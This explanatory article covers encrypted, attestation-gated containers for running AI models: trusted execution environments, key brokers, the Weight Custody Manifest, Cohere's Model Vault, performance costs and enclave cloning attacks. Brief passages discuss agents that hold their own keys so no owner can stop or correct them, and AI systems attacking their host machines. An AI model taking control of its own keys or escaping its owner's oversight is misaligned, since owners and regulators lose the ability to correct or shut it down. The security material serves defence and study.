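# Encrypted, permission-locked containers for running AI systems

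## What is a sealed container for an AI system, and who would want one?

A sealed container for an AI system is a runtime environment in which the model stays encrypted to outsiders and runs only under conditions set by whoever controls the decryption key. Those conditions might include a particular type of processor, a particular version of the software around the model, or the key holder's continuing consent. Cloud companies already sell such services, and researchers have proposed stricter versions for models that would be dangerous if stolen.

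Suppose a model builder in one country sells a diagnostic model to a hospital in another. The hospital is not allowed to send patient records abroad, so the model has to run on the hospital's own servers. The builder encrypts the model before shipping it, and wants the hospital to be able to use it without reading it. The hospital will be running software it cannot fully inspect on scans and case notes, so it wants some proof that none of this material is sent back to the builder.

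### What ordinary encryption leaves exposed

The builder's main asset is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A commercial assistant contains billions or even trillions of them (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025, *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI*). Anyone who has the weights in readable form can run, copy or alter the model.

Two reasons to guard a model's weights are cost and safety. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. Many of a model's safeguards are in its weights, and the paper cites research in which further training on relatively few examples removed them and left the model's abilities intact. A thief could then distribute an unrestricted version that the builder would have no way to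 fix or restrict.

Ordinary encryption protects the weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. RAND, an American research institute, includes both protections in its list of security controls for model weights. Neither helps once the hospital starts using the model, because running it consists largely of multiplying the input by the weights, layer after layer, and the processor needs the unencrypted weights to do this. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, starts from the premise that the computation requires full access to weights, inputs and outputs. It describes homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data without decrypting it, as too immature for models of this size. On an ordinary server, the weights are therefore readable in memory while the model runs, and an administrator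 who controls the operating system, in this example a hospital employee, can copy them.

### What the container restricts

A sealed container is meant to limit four things that the hospital could otherwise do. The hospital could copy the readable weights, or move the model to machines that the builder never approved, such as those of a sister clinic or a reseller. It could return the system to a saved state from before a licence expired or a security fix arrived, which security papers call rollback. It could also modify the weights or the software around them, for instance by training the safeguards away. Anyone may copy the encrypted file, since it is useless without the key, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept keeping it in ordinary cloud storage.

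A description of a container therefore has to include who holds the key. If the builder holds it, the builder can decline to renew access, as with a licence. If the hospital holds it, the hospital can use the same hardware to protect its own models. The key can also be split among several people so that none of them can open the container alone. If the key exists only inside the container, nobody outside controls the container.

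The term "sealed container" covers a loose group of designs, with no single standard. The commercial versions use server processors with a protected mode, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer in their clouds. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licences bound to hardware, so that weights licensed for one device cannot move to another. Gekker and colleagues describe a "secure weight module", a purpose-built device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant boundary, with no operating system to attack. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies similar ideas to a whole data centre, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Cryptographic boxes would rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware, and self-sovereign agents would hold their own keys. Even the commercial products lack a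 common standard for proving that they are secure and working as intended, and Gekker and colleagues list this as one of the obstacles to wider use.

### The parts of the lock

The host is whoever owns or administers the machine the container runs on. In the example, the hospital is the host. If it rented its servers, the cloud company would be the host.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that is meant to stop the host from reading or altering the code and data inside. Knodel and colleagues compare it to a lockbox in which a program receives inputs and returns outputs through a single opening, and nobody can watch or interfere while it runs. Some TEEs hold one program, while others, called confidential virtual machines, hold a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on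 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) examines a set-up in which the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never has. The protection in this set-up also covers the graphics chips (GPUs) that do most of a model's arithmetic, and the links between the chips.

Inside the TEE, though, the weights are unencrypted. Knodel and colleagues warn against treating a TEE as interchangeable with encryption, because the two can fail for unrelated reasons. Widely used encryption relies on mathematical problems that have withstood decades of scrutiny, while a TEE relies on a chip's design and the good conduct of everyone who manufactured, assembled and installed it.

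A measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint of the software loaded into the TEE. It is a hash, a short string of digits that changes if anything in the software changes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that this software be a generic loader with no secrets in it, which decrypts and runs whatever model the builder supplies. The loader's fingerprint therefore doesn't show which model is running. *Attestable Audit* (2026) solves this problem with a server program that computes a fingerprint of the weights and adds it to the evidence. Anyone can read the program's code, so outsiders can trust the fingerprint once they have checked the program. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also fingerprints the weights, once at start-up, to avoid repeating the work for every query. A hospital whose regulator had approved one particular version of a diagnostic model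 would care at least as much as the builder about which model is running.

Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that reports the measurement. It lets the builder check from another country what the hospital's machine is running. The signature is reliable only if the signing key is secure. That key traces back to a root of trust, usually the chip maker's, on which every later check depends. An attacker who obtained the root key could forge attestations for any software.

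The last part is the key broker, the service that checks the attestation and releases the decryption key if the measurement is on its approved list. With these parts in place, the builder and the hospital need to trust each other much less, but both depend on a chip maker and on whoever runs the broker.

### Two directions of protection

Programmers have long used sandboxes, environments that limit what a program can do to anything outside them. A web browser runs a page's code in a sandbox so that the page cannot read the user's files. A TEE instead protects the program from the machine's owner. People easily confuse the two because both isolate a piece of software.

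Trusted computing, such as a TEE, can offer two guarantees, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that the output came from running the stated program on the stated input. Confidentiality means that outsiders see only what the program is set to reveal. Neither guarantees that the program is a good one. If the diagnostic model misses tumours, or if somebody has hidden malicious code in the software around it, a TEE will still run it faithfully. It will also hinder the hospital's security staff, because the hardware disables the debugging tools they would normally use to look inside.

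Practical designs borrow from both traditions. The container in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design can communicate with the outside only through one predefined channel, which makes it harder for weights to leak and limits what the program can reach. Attacks by an AI system on the machines hosting it are still a separate problem from attacks by the host on the AI, and Gekker and colleagues score them separately. The hospital in the example would want a sandbox around the builder's TEE.

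### Who wants the lock, and against whom

The builder has to guard against its own customer and anyone who breaks into the customer's network. Without a lock, the builder can either keep the model on its own servers and have the hospital send queries, or hand over the weights and rely on a contract. Gekker and colleagues expect sealed deployment to let companies that do not publish their weights run models on hardware they do not own, including the servers of customers whose data must stay where it is.

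The hospital worries about the builder and, if it rents servers, about the cloud operator. Microsoft's Azure cloud already has a service meant to address this worry, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) takes as a precedent. It runs a language model in a confidential virtual machine, under a publicly checkable policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. The lock helps the hospital only if somebody other than the builder can examine the software inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a builder who compiles the container's program alone could secretly add a way to reveal the data. They prefer source code that all parties can audit and a build process that each party can repeat to check that the finished program matches the code.

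Governments, by contrast, fear that a foreign supplier, or the supplier's own government, will cut off a service their country relies on. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. To comply, Anthropic shut both models off for every customer (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*). The administration had lifted the restrictions by 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

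The order concerned access to a company's models in general, so it is only indirect evidence about sealed containers. A model on the hospital's own servers would keep working during such an order only if the container could still obtain its key. A key broker in the builder's country is subject to the same government as the builder, and the exporting state may well see that control as the lock's main advantage.

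Guardians are people or bodies whose consent the AI needs to run, move or change. They guard against misuse by anyone, including the builder. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise the possibility of hiding the weights even from the company that trains them, starting with the first stage of training. They also suggest keeping the key service offline except when the weights need decrypting. A person who connects it by hand is in effect a guardian.

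In the oddest case, the container protects the AI from everyone, including its owner. A TEE that shuts out the host can do this if the only key is inside. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI agents with decentralised systems and cryptocurrency. This could happen without the AI seeking independence, because a developer could set it up deliberately or carelessly fail to ensure that someone keeps a spare key.

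### Three meanings of "sovereignty"

The word "sovereignty" comes up in discussions of all these arrangements, and it can refer to the customer, the state or the AI.

For a customer, sovereignty usually means control over the tools and data that the organisation uses. Falconer's *Open weights and sovereign AI* (2026), a software vendor's guide and therefore not a neutral source, defines "weight sovereignty" as the ability to download, inspect, modify and run a model on one's own infrastructure. By that standard, a sealed model gives the hospital little sovereignty, because the hospital can only run it. The guide distinguishes this from "context sovereignty", which is control over the institutional knowledge that a model reads before it answers. The hospital has more of this kind, because its records stay on its premises, provided that the container has no hidden way to send data out.

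For a state, sovereignty concerns whether its hospitals can keep working under its own laws when a foreign company or government objects. Keeping the servers on national soil is not enough if the key is held abroad. A hospital may be happy with a foreign lock that its health ministry considers an unacceptable dependency.

An AI system would have sovereignty of its own if it controlled its keys and resources, so that its operation did not depend on one human owner. This tends to weaken the other two kinds of sovereignty. If no owner can stop a system, the hospital cannot correct it and the state will struggle to regulate it.

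### How security researchers rank confidential computing

Confidential computing is the usual name for protecting data with TEEs while a processor works on it. Gekker and colleagues, most of them at RAND or the security company Irregular, ranked it against other possible projects in their 2026 agenda for the AI security field. They began with five scoping interviews and a preliminary list of 60 projects. At a workshop, seven people from industry, four from government and three from civil society added ideas and rated each project for importance. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers searched public sources for existing work on it.

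Confidential computing ranked fourth of 68 projects in importance, with a mean score of 42.73. Raters marked each project from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted those marks to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so the mean mostly reflects how many raters gave a 5. For example, four 5s and seven 4s would average 42.7. The raters also disagreed unusually little about it. Their original marks had a standard deviation of 0.52, compared with a range of 0.50 to 1.34 across all projects. The secure weight module, a purpose-built device for storing and running weights, ranked eighth.

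There were few raters, and the organisers found them largely through professional networks, so the exact rankings deserve less weight than the broad agreement. Irregular also has a commercial interest, since it sells security testing and audits, and a disclosure in the paper says that several of the paper's recommendations could enlarge that market. The disclosure does not name confidential computing among these recommendations, but Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, wrote the white paper on the subject with Anthropic.

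The same project has the lowest cost-effectiveness score, 0.02, of the 20 in the paper's table. This looks like a verdict that the work is poor value, but the formula suggests a milder reading:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The formula lowers a project's score for being difficult and for being in a crowded field. The published figures imply a divisor of roughly 2,000 for confidential computing, compared with about 4 for the top scorer, a public library of security guidance. Microsoft and OpenAI are already collaborating on confidential systems for running models, as are Amazon and Anthropic. The formula divides credit equally among all existing efforts, whatever their size, so one more project gets very little credit.

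*Expert Survey* (2025), an earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, placed confidential computing among eight areas that experts considered highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. The others included access control, supply-chain integrity and managing the keys that protect model weights, all of which a working sealed container also needs.

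## How does the container decide whether to unlock the model?

The encrypted weights of the diagnostic model are already on the hospital's disks, but the key broker holds the key. When the hospital starts the model, the broker sends the key only if the TEE's attestation meets conditions that the builder set in advance. Engineers call this attestation-gated key release. It doesn't use the hospital's passwords or administrator accounts, so a stolen server with the right chips and software might well get the key unless the conditions also restrict which machines can receive it.

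### What the builder prepares

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* is part of the company's guide to running proprietary models on a customer's own servers, as in the hospital example. The builder first packages the software that will load the model, signs the package, encrypts the weights and writes the release policy. The supplier of the confidential-computing software and the operator of the machines then register reference values, which are the measurements the package, the virtual machine and the GPU should produce if nobody has altered them. Because the hospital is the operator here, the builder would be wise to check those values itself, since one wrong entry could admit software the builder never approved.

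Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a common arrangement in which one key encrypts the model's weights and a second key encrypts the first key. The second key stays in the key service, while the encrypted first key can accompany the model. The service therefore has to decrypt only the first key, which is short however large the model is.

### The exchange, message by message

Write R for the runtime, the software inside the TEE on the hospital's machine, and B for the broker. K is the key to the model, C the encrypted weights and W the readable ones. In simplified form, the exchange goes like this:

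1. R → B: request for K
2. B → R: n
3. R → B: pk, E₁, E₂
4. B → R: Enc(pk, K), if every check passes
5. Inside R: recover K with sk, then W = Dec(K, C)

The n in step 2 is a challenge, a random number that the broker issues once and never accepts again. Before step 3 the runtime generates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, pk, but only the secret key, sk, can decrypt the result, and sk stays inside the TEE. E₁ and E₂ are the evidence from the processor and the GPU:

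E₁ = Sign(processor's key; m, n, pk)

E₂ = Sign(GPU's key; g, n)

Here m is the measurement of the software in the TEE, and g is the GPU's report on its own firmware and settings.

The challenge prevents someone from recording acceptable evidence and sending it again months later, after the machine has changed. The temporary key, pk, prevents an unapproved program from using another machine's evidence. Suppose a hospital employee runs an unapproved program, forwards the broker's challenge to an approved machine, and passes off that machine's evidence as the program's own. If the evidence did not include pk, the broker would send K to the unapproved program. With pk inside the signed evidence, the employee can still forward every message but receives only Enc(pk, K), which only the approved machine can open.

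The outline in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 paper includes the temporary key but lists no challenge. The temporary key gives some protection against replay, because the model's decryption key would come back encrypted, and opening it would require a secret that the old session has probably discarded. But the temporary key does not prove that the machine is still in an acceptable state. The newer designs from NVIDIA and others include both a temporary key and a challenge.

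### What the broker checks

The decision is a list of conditions joined by "and", so a single failure is enough for a refusal:

release K only if the evidence is genuine, no certificate in it is revoked, n is the current challenge, m ∈ A, and the settings of the processor and GPU are acceptable

A is the set of measurements that the builder has approved.

The broker checks that the evidence is genuine by following a chain of certificates from the key that signed it to the chip maker's root key. It must also check whether the maker has withdrawn any of those certificates, for instance because a key leaked. For GPUs, NVIDIA runs a remote service that does much of this. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, of Intel and NVIDIA, the service fetches the reference measurements for a GPU and checks the certificates' status with a separate NVIDIA service. A hospital that depended on these services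 would probably need to reach them whenever the model restarted.

The measurement m must exactly match a value in A. A security patch to the loading software changes m, just as malicious code would, so the builder has to add the new value to A before the hospital can restart with the patched version. The builder also has to remove old values. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of attacks in which someone deliberately runs a retired version of the TEE's program that has a known flaw. If that version's measurement is still in A, the broker releases the key to it, and the attacker uses the flaw to extract the weights.

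A genuine chip running approved software can still be in an unsafe mode, such as debug mode, which lets the host watch the program run. *Verifying Your Deployment*, a guide to a service from the Canadian AI company Cohere, covers several settings on AMD processors: whether the host may debug the virtual machine, whether an agent could move it to another host, whether two threads share a processor core (which can leak information), and whether the firmware meets a minimum security version. Some of these checks call for judgement. On Intel processors, Cohere's system warns about firmware that is behind on patches but still allows the connection. A builder that refused the key in that case would be safer, but could leave the hospital without its model each time Intel published an update.

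In practice, several programs share the broker's job. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the sequence. An agent inside the virtual machine gathers the evidence and sends it to the broker, which forwards it to an attestation service. That service gets known-good measurements from another program and may pass the hardware evidence on to NVIDIA or Intel. If the evidence passes, the broker gives the agent a token, the agent exchanges the token for the key, and another helper inside the virtual machine gives the key to the model's software. The builder relies on all of these programs being correct and honestly run. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service among the threats the architecture does not protect against.

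### A worked case: the Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published an open standard for this kind of exchange in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the release as a developer preview of the specification, a Python software kit and a public test suite. The standard is for builders whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure they control, including clouds that keep data within one country.

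The manifest is a file that identifies a specific set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, describes these conditions, which include the accepted measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence that the broker must receive. The builder and a custodian, who operates the key-release service, both sign the policy. The standard leaves the choice of custodian to the parties.

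Two signatures are not enough, because anyone can write a manifest that accepts their own software, generate two keys and sign it correctly. The broker therefore has to know beforehand which manifest applies. In Siddique's example, that manifest's identity is fixed at the broker before any request arrives.

The example then makes two requests. In the first, the runtime reports the approved measurement, and the program prints that it has released the key. The second request gets its own fresh challenge and otherwise differs only in its measurement, which now stands for a modified serving program. The broker refuses it with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". In the hospital's case, the broker would also refuse the key if an engineer added a few lines to the serving software to save the weights to disk. But it would still release the key if the approved version already contained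 such a function, as Agentic AI Foundation's article acknowledges, so somebody has to review the program for ways of exporting weights before anyone approves its measurement.

#### Renewal

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event, after which it adds no delay to individual requests. But a check at start-up gives little assurance about the container's state a month later, and a builder who relied on it could not withdraw access from a model that was already running.

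The Weight Custody Manifest requires the runtime to renew its authorization at set intervals. If it does not renew in time, it must stop serving and wipe the key. The builder can therefore end access by refusing a renewal, without reaching the hospital's machine. If the hospital removed this rule from the software, the edited version would have a different measurement and would not get the key at the next start.

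This mechanism depends on details that a specification cannot settle for every deployment. The runtime needs a trusted source of time, since a host that could slow the clock could postpone the deadline. Wiping the key does not stop a running model, because the decrypted weights are already in memory. The serving software must also stop the model and clear the weights. The Agentic AI Foundation cautions in its article that changing a state in a Python program does not prove that a production system has erased its memory.

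#### What the 91 tests cover

The public test suite contains 91 cases at four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10). They cover signatures on manifests, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from a locked one. The reference software passes all of them.

Passing the test cases shows that the protocol's logic works as written. The cases use synthetic evidence signed under made-up root certificates, and they do not verify GPUs cryptographically. The public demonstration is even further from a real deployment. Pogorelec reports that it runs the broker and the protected workload together in one ordinary Python process and uses a placeholder for the key. Neither the test cases nor the demonstration uses a TEE, so neither shows whether a particular server can keep the weights secret. A builder would have to test that on the machine they plan to use.

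OPAQUE reports that it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The company built the software kit twice, independently, and got identical output across 5,948 files, which is a good sign for outsiders who want to repeat the build. The hardware runs are better evidence than the test suite that the design can work in practice, although OPAQUE chose the machines and ran the tests. They don't change the fact that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a sound chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key, and researchers have documented physical attacks on such hardware.

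Siddique told Pogorelec that existing confidential AI protects the customer, whereas the new standard "protects the model from the customer". This gives the standard slightly too much credit, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic had explained more than a year earlier how to hide a model from the customer who hosts it. The manifest adds a common, signed format for the conditions, which the builder, the customer and an auditor can all read. Its usefulness will depend on whether other companies write their own software for it.

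### Extending the lock from the processor to the GPU

So far the key has only reached the processor. The GPUs are separate devices, and the weights must get to them without being read by the host on the way.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to do this. If the GPU has its own TEE, that TEE can hold the only usable key, and the processor passes along encrypted data it cannot read. If both devices have TEEs, the processor's TEE can instead decrypt the weights, re-encrypt them for the GPU and send them over, and the GPU decrypts them in its own memory. A third method attaches an ordinary GPU to the processor's TEE and uses hardware controls to keep other programs from accessing the GPU. Data then travels unencrypted between the two, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that this method is not fully secure.

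The systems that cloud companies now build around NVIDIA's chips have two TEEs, one in the processor and one in the GPU. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into the GPU during manufacture, which lets the GPU produce the evidence E₂. The processor and GPU then set up an authenticated, encrypted session, as Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* describes for its own service. GPUs normally fetch data directly from the processor's memory, but in confidential mode they can't access it. Instead, the processor encrypts the data and copies it to a shared staging area, called a bounce buffer, from which the GPU collects and decrypts it. The processor sends commands to the GPU the same way.

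The model's weights are not encrypted inside the GPU. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) explains that the GPU's memory and computing cores work on readable data, so the chip's isolation and the difficulty of physically accessing it protect the weights there.

Large models need several GPUs, which constantly exchange partial results. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the links between GPUs are encrypted. On the previous generation, Hopper, confidential mode isolates the group of GPUs from everything else but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. A builder worried that a customer might physically tap those links would have reason to list only Blackwell in its policy. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 servers support confidential mode across up to eight GPUs. Models that need several servers are harder to protect, and NVIDIA's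 *Sizing and Performance* excludes them on platforms that lack confidential computing across servers.

### Parties and trusted parts in Anthropic's design

Pattern Labs and Anthropic organise their design around three parties: a model owner, a data owner and a service provider that runs the machines. Each treats the other two as possible attackers. In the example, the builder is the model owner, and the hospital is both the data owner and the service provider. The hospital therefore does not have to hide patient records from its own servers, but the builder has more reason to worry about hiding the weights from the hospital, which has physical access to the machines.

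The design has three parts. An inference service runs the model, a provisioning procedure encrypts it beforehand, and a build environment produces the program that will run inside the TEE. Some of the inference service's programs run outside the TEE. They start the TEE and carry encrypted traffic in and out of it, but the design does not rely on them for secrecy. Even an attacker who controls the whole server, the network and the storage should be unable to read what is inside the TEE.

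The system still depends on many components not failing. These include the processor and GPU with their firmware and drivers, the encryption algorithms, the key service, and all software in the TEE, including the operating system kernel and the machine-learning library. Some designs also depend on the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. The paper advises starting from an empty software image and adding only what the model needs. Compilers and other build tools must also be secure. The paper cites a 2016 security talk showing that developers using Intel's SGX, an earlier kind of TEE, had downloaded build tools over an unencrypted connection, where someone on the network could have inserted malware.

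The location of the key service affects how easily someone can get around the checks. The paper compares three options:

- A cloud company's own key service, in the builder's account, is the most convenient. But an intruder who takes over that account can edit the release policy and grant themselves the key, without touching the TEE.
- A key service on the builder's own machine avoids this. The builder then has to secure it, connect it over an outside network and verify attestations correctly, none of which is easy.
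- A key service inside the TEE generates the key there and never lets it out. RAND's recommendations for the most dangerous models effectively require this option. Some current TEEs have no permanent storage of their own, though, which makes such a service awkward to build.

The first option would make little sense for the hospital, which runs its own servers, unless the builder was willing to trust a cloud company as well.

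This is a reference design with no measurements from a working system, and it covers only protection while the model is answering requests. According to the paper, a careless backup of the unencrypted weights would defeat that protection.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call for source code that every party can audit, which goes further than NVIDIA's guidance. NVIDIA says the parties usually do not need unrestricted access to each other's code if they agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network connections and logging rules, but that deployments with regulated data may still need source review. A hospital deployment is a clear example, especially as NVIDIA says its design does not cover malicious software from the model provider. The hospital can at least restrict the container's network connections, which would make it harder for a hidden function to send scans abroad.

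### Cohere's Model Vault: the customer does the checking

The same hardware can protect a customer's data from the company that supplies the model. On 16 September 2026, Cohere added this protection to Model Vault, its service for running its models on machines dedicated to one customer. Existing customers pay nothing extra for it, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026).

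With Model Vault, the customer's software decides whether to send a request to Cohere's machine, whereas with the Weight Custody Manifest, a broker decides whether to send a key to the customer's machine. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the customer runs a small program called a proxy, which fetches a public key from the service together with evidence about the TEE that generated it. If the evidence is good and covers that key, the proxy encrypts the request so that only the TEE can read it. Otherwise it refuses to connect and sends no data. The logic is nearly the same as in steps 2 to 4 above, with a patient's scan in place of the model key.

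Who checks the evidence depends on the processor. On AMD machines, the proxy sends its own challenge and checks the processor's evidence itself, but relies on NVIDIA's service for the GPU. On Intel machines, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the proxy then checks. This means the customer has to trust one more outside service, although Intel provides some reassurance through cryptographic proof that the service was running unmodified code inside TEEs.

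Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens once, when the machine starts, or with every request. According to Cohere's documentation, the proxy checks at the start of every session, and each response comes with a certificate that the customer's software can examine. Model Vault's app also shows a green shield, but Cohere tells customers not to rely on it because nothing ties the display to the connection that carries their data.

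According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the arrangement shuts out Cohere's own staff, the cloud provider and anyone who controls the host's software. They can still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they are for, and the operator can stop the service at any time. It is unclear how much of the code outsiders can inspect. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software, but according to Cohere's documentation, the code inside the TEE is already open, apart from some low-level components from the hardware and cloud suppliers. A customer with strict requirements should check which parts it can rebuild today.

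Model Vault would not work for the hospital if the law required patient records to stay on the hospital's own servers. It also doesn't have to hide the weights from the customer, who never receives them. But both kinds of check could be used on the hospital's TEE. The builder's broker could examine it before releasing the key, and the hospital's own software could examine it before sending it any scans.

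### The cost in speed

Verma and Drean are independent of NVIDIA, but they work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference, so they have a stake in the subject. They ran the same models on the same machines with the whole confidential set-up switched on and then off, usually once per setting. Some of their results appear below beside NVIDIA's. A token is a word or part of a word, and LoRA is a less expensive form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights.

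| Task | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text, software tuned for confidential mode | Blackwell | as little as 1% more delay per token | Verma and Drean |
| Generating text, untuned software, many requests at once | Blackwell | about 30% more delay per token | Verma and Drean |
| Generating text, untuned software, few requests at once | Blackwell | over 100% more delay per token | Verma and Drean |
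| Full training, Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300 (Blackwell) | 21.0% less throughput | Verma and Drean |
| LoRA training, Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300 (Blackwell) | 29.7% less throughput | Verma and Drean |
| Full training, Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200 (Hopper) | 18.0% less throughput | Verma and Drean |
| LoRA training, Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200 (Hopper) | 32.3% less throughput | Verma and Drean |
| Generating text, Qwen 3.5 397B, tuned software | B300 (Blackwell) | 1.0% to 7.5% less throughput | NVIDIA (vendor's figures) |

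NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 settings in its table reach that level, and the average loss across all 14 is just under 4%. These figures are compatible with outside measurements, because NVIDIA used software modified specifically for confidential mode, and Verma and Drean also found small losses with tuned software. *GPU Confidential Computing*, a post on the personal blog mohakchugh.is-a.dev, quotes an earlier benchmark, run on Hopper in 2024, that also found a small loss, below 7% for most requests.

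Confidential mode adds almost no time to the arithmetic on the GPU, because the GPU works on readable data. Verma and Drean trace the slowdown to the traffic to and from the GPU. The command the processor sends to start a piece of work on a B300 normally takes 7.4 microseconds, but takes 26 in confidential mode. A single step can involve hundreds or thousands of these commands. Most modern software avoids much of the delay by recording a sequence of them once and replaying it with a single command. When the researchers turned this feature off, the overhead of confidential mode rose by another 25 to 35 percentage points.

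A second delay comes after each token. The GPU has to send its chosen token to the processor, which can usually prepare the next step while that small message is on its way. In confidential mode, the copy can block the program that schedules the work, leaving the GPU idle. Tuned software moves the wait to a separate thread. This explains much of the gap between the first rows of the table. It also explains why a busy server slows down less, since each step handles many requests and the fixed delays are spread over more arithmetic. A hospital that sent the model one case at a time would see a slowdown near the high end of the range, unless the builder had shipped tuned software.

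When a model is split across GPUs, each exchange between them takes an extra 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell. Verma and Drean attribute this delay to work done for each operation by NVIDIA's firmware, which outsiders cannot examine. Encryption of the links is probably not the main cause, since Hopper has a similar delay and leaves those links unencrypted.

Starting the model also takes longer. The normally faster route from processor to GPU drops from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11, while the ordinary route runs at 15. Sending a terabyte of weights over one link by the faster route would therefore take between one and a half and four minutes instead of about 18 seconds. The ordinary route would take a little over a minute. Attestation and key release add more time, but NVIDIA gives no general figures for them. It advises customers to measure both on the system they intend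 to use, along with how that system behaves after updates to firmware, drivers and the key-release service.

Hardware that encrypts traffic between devices should eventually make the bounce buffer unnecessary, once operating systems such as Linux support it. Until then, most reductions in overhead have to come from the software that runs the model. The broker's measurement includes that software, so the builder has to review and approve each improved version.

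## Can the lock stop a model from being copied, moved, rewound or changed?

Once the broker has released the key, the hospital's server has everything it needs to run the diagnostic model. The builder still wants to limit how many copies run, which machines they run on, which saved state they start from and how they can be changed. The processor enforces some of these limits by itself, while others depend on a service outside the hospital that keeps count.

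### Counting the running copies

The hospital can copy the encrypted file freely, so the builder can only limit how many instances run, since each needs the key. If the licence allows one instance, the broker can refuse a second request for the key. But on some hardware, a second instance can get the key without asking the broker.

*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on Intel's SGX, which isolates a single program in a protected area called an enclave. SGX blocks some copying. The host can't duplicate a running enclave, because the processor won't assign one enclave's encrypted memory to another. The host also can't use an enclave's saved data on a different machine, because SGX encrypts ("seals") it with a key that depends on the processor. But the host can start the same program several times on one machine.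 The instances have the same measurement and therefore the same sealing key, and Intel acknowledges that it has no mechanism for telling them apart.

Suppose the builder's loader ran on SGX and sealed the model's key to disk so that the hospital could restart it without contacting the broker. The hospital could then start five more loaders, and each would read the key from the disk, but the broker would have recorded only one release of it. The builder can prevent this by making every instance request the key from the broker each time it starts, but then no instance can start while the broker is unreachable.

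Briongos and colleagues analysed 72 SGX applications and found 14 vulnerable to cloning. Eleven had no protection against it. The other three used a monotonic counter, a number that can only go up, which stopped the host from restoring old data but not from running two clones side by side. One of the 14 was a key-management service, like the builder's broker. None of the seven machine-learning applications was vulnerable, but the researchers counted only attacks that exploited an enclave's state in a meaningful way. Running five unlicensed copies of a diagnostic model would probably not have counted, even though the builder would lose five licence fees.

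Clones also let a host choose between results. *The Forking Way* (2024) describes a test on Ten, a blockchain system that processes transactions inside enclaves. The researchers cloned a Ten enclave and gave both copies the same input. Each copy added its own random number, so the results differed, and a small program passed on the more favourable one. Language models usually make random choices as they write, so a hospital could run a difficult case through two instances and file the report it preferred. The suggested remedy is to give each enclave a one-off identity that recipients of the results can track.

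Some defences work on the hospital's machine. *SinClave* (2023) proposes enclaves that can each exist only once. CloneBuster (Briongos et al., 2023) has each instance fill the same part of the processor's cache with its own data and time how long rereading that data takes. If a clone is running, the two keep pushing each other's data out, and rereading slows down. Even alongside a program that used the cache heavily, CloneBuster achieved an F1 score of up to 0.99, where 1 would mean no missed clones and no false alarms.

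### Copying a model through its answers

The hospital can also copy what the model does without seeing its weights, by saving the model's answers and training a second model to give the same ones. This technique is called distillation. A container can't prevent it, because the container has to give the hospital the answers. If the hospital processed 500 scans a day, it would collect more than 180,000 pairs of scans and answers in a year of ordinary use.

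Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, a proposal for models that people can download but use only with the owner's permission, put this limit into mathematical form. They prove that a user who collects N answers can, with probability at least 1 − δ, build an imitation with an average squared error of at most ε, provided that

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

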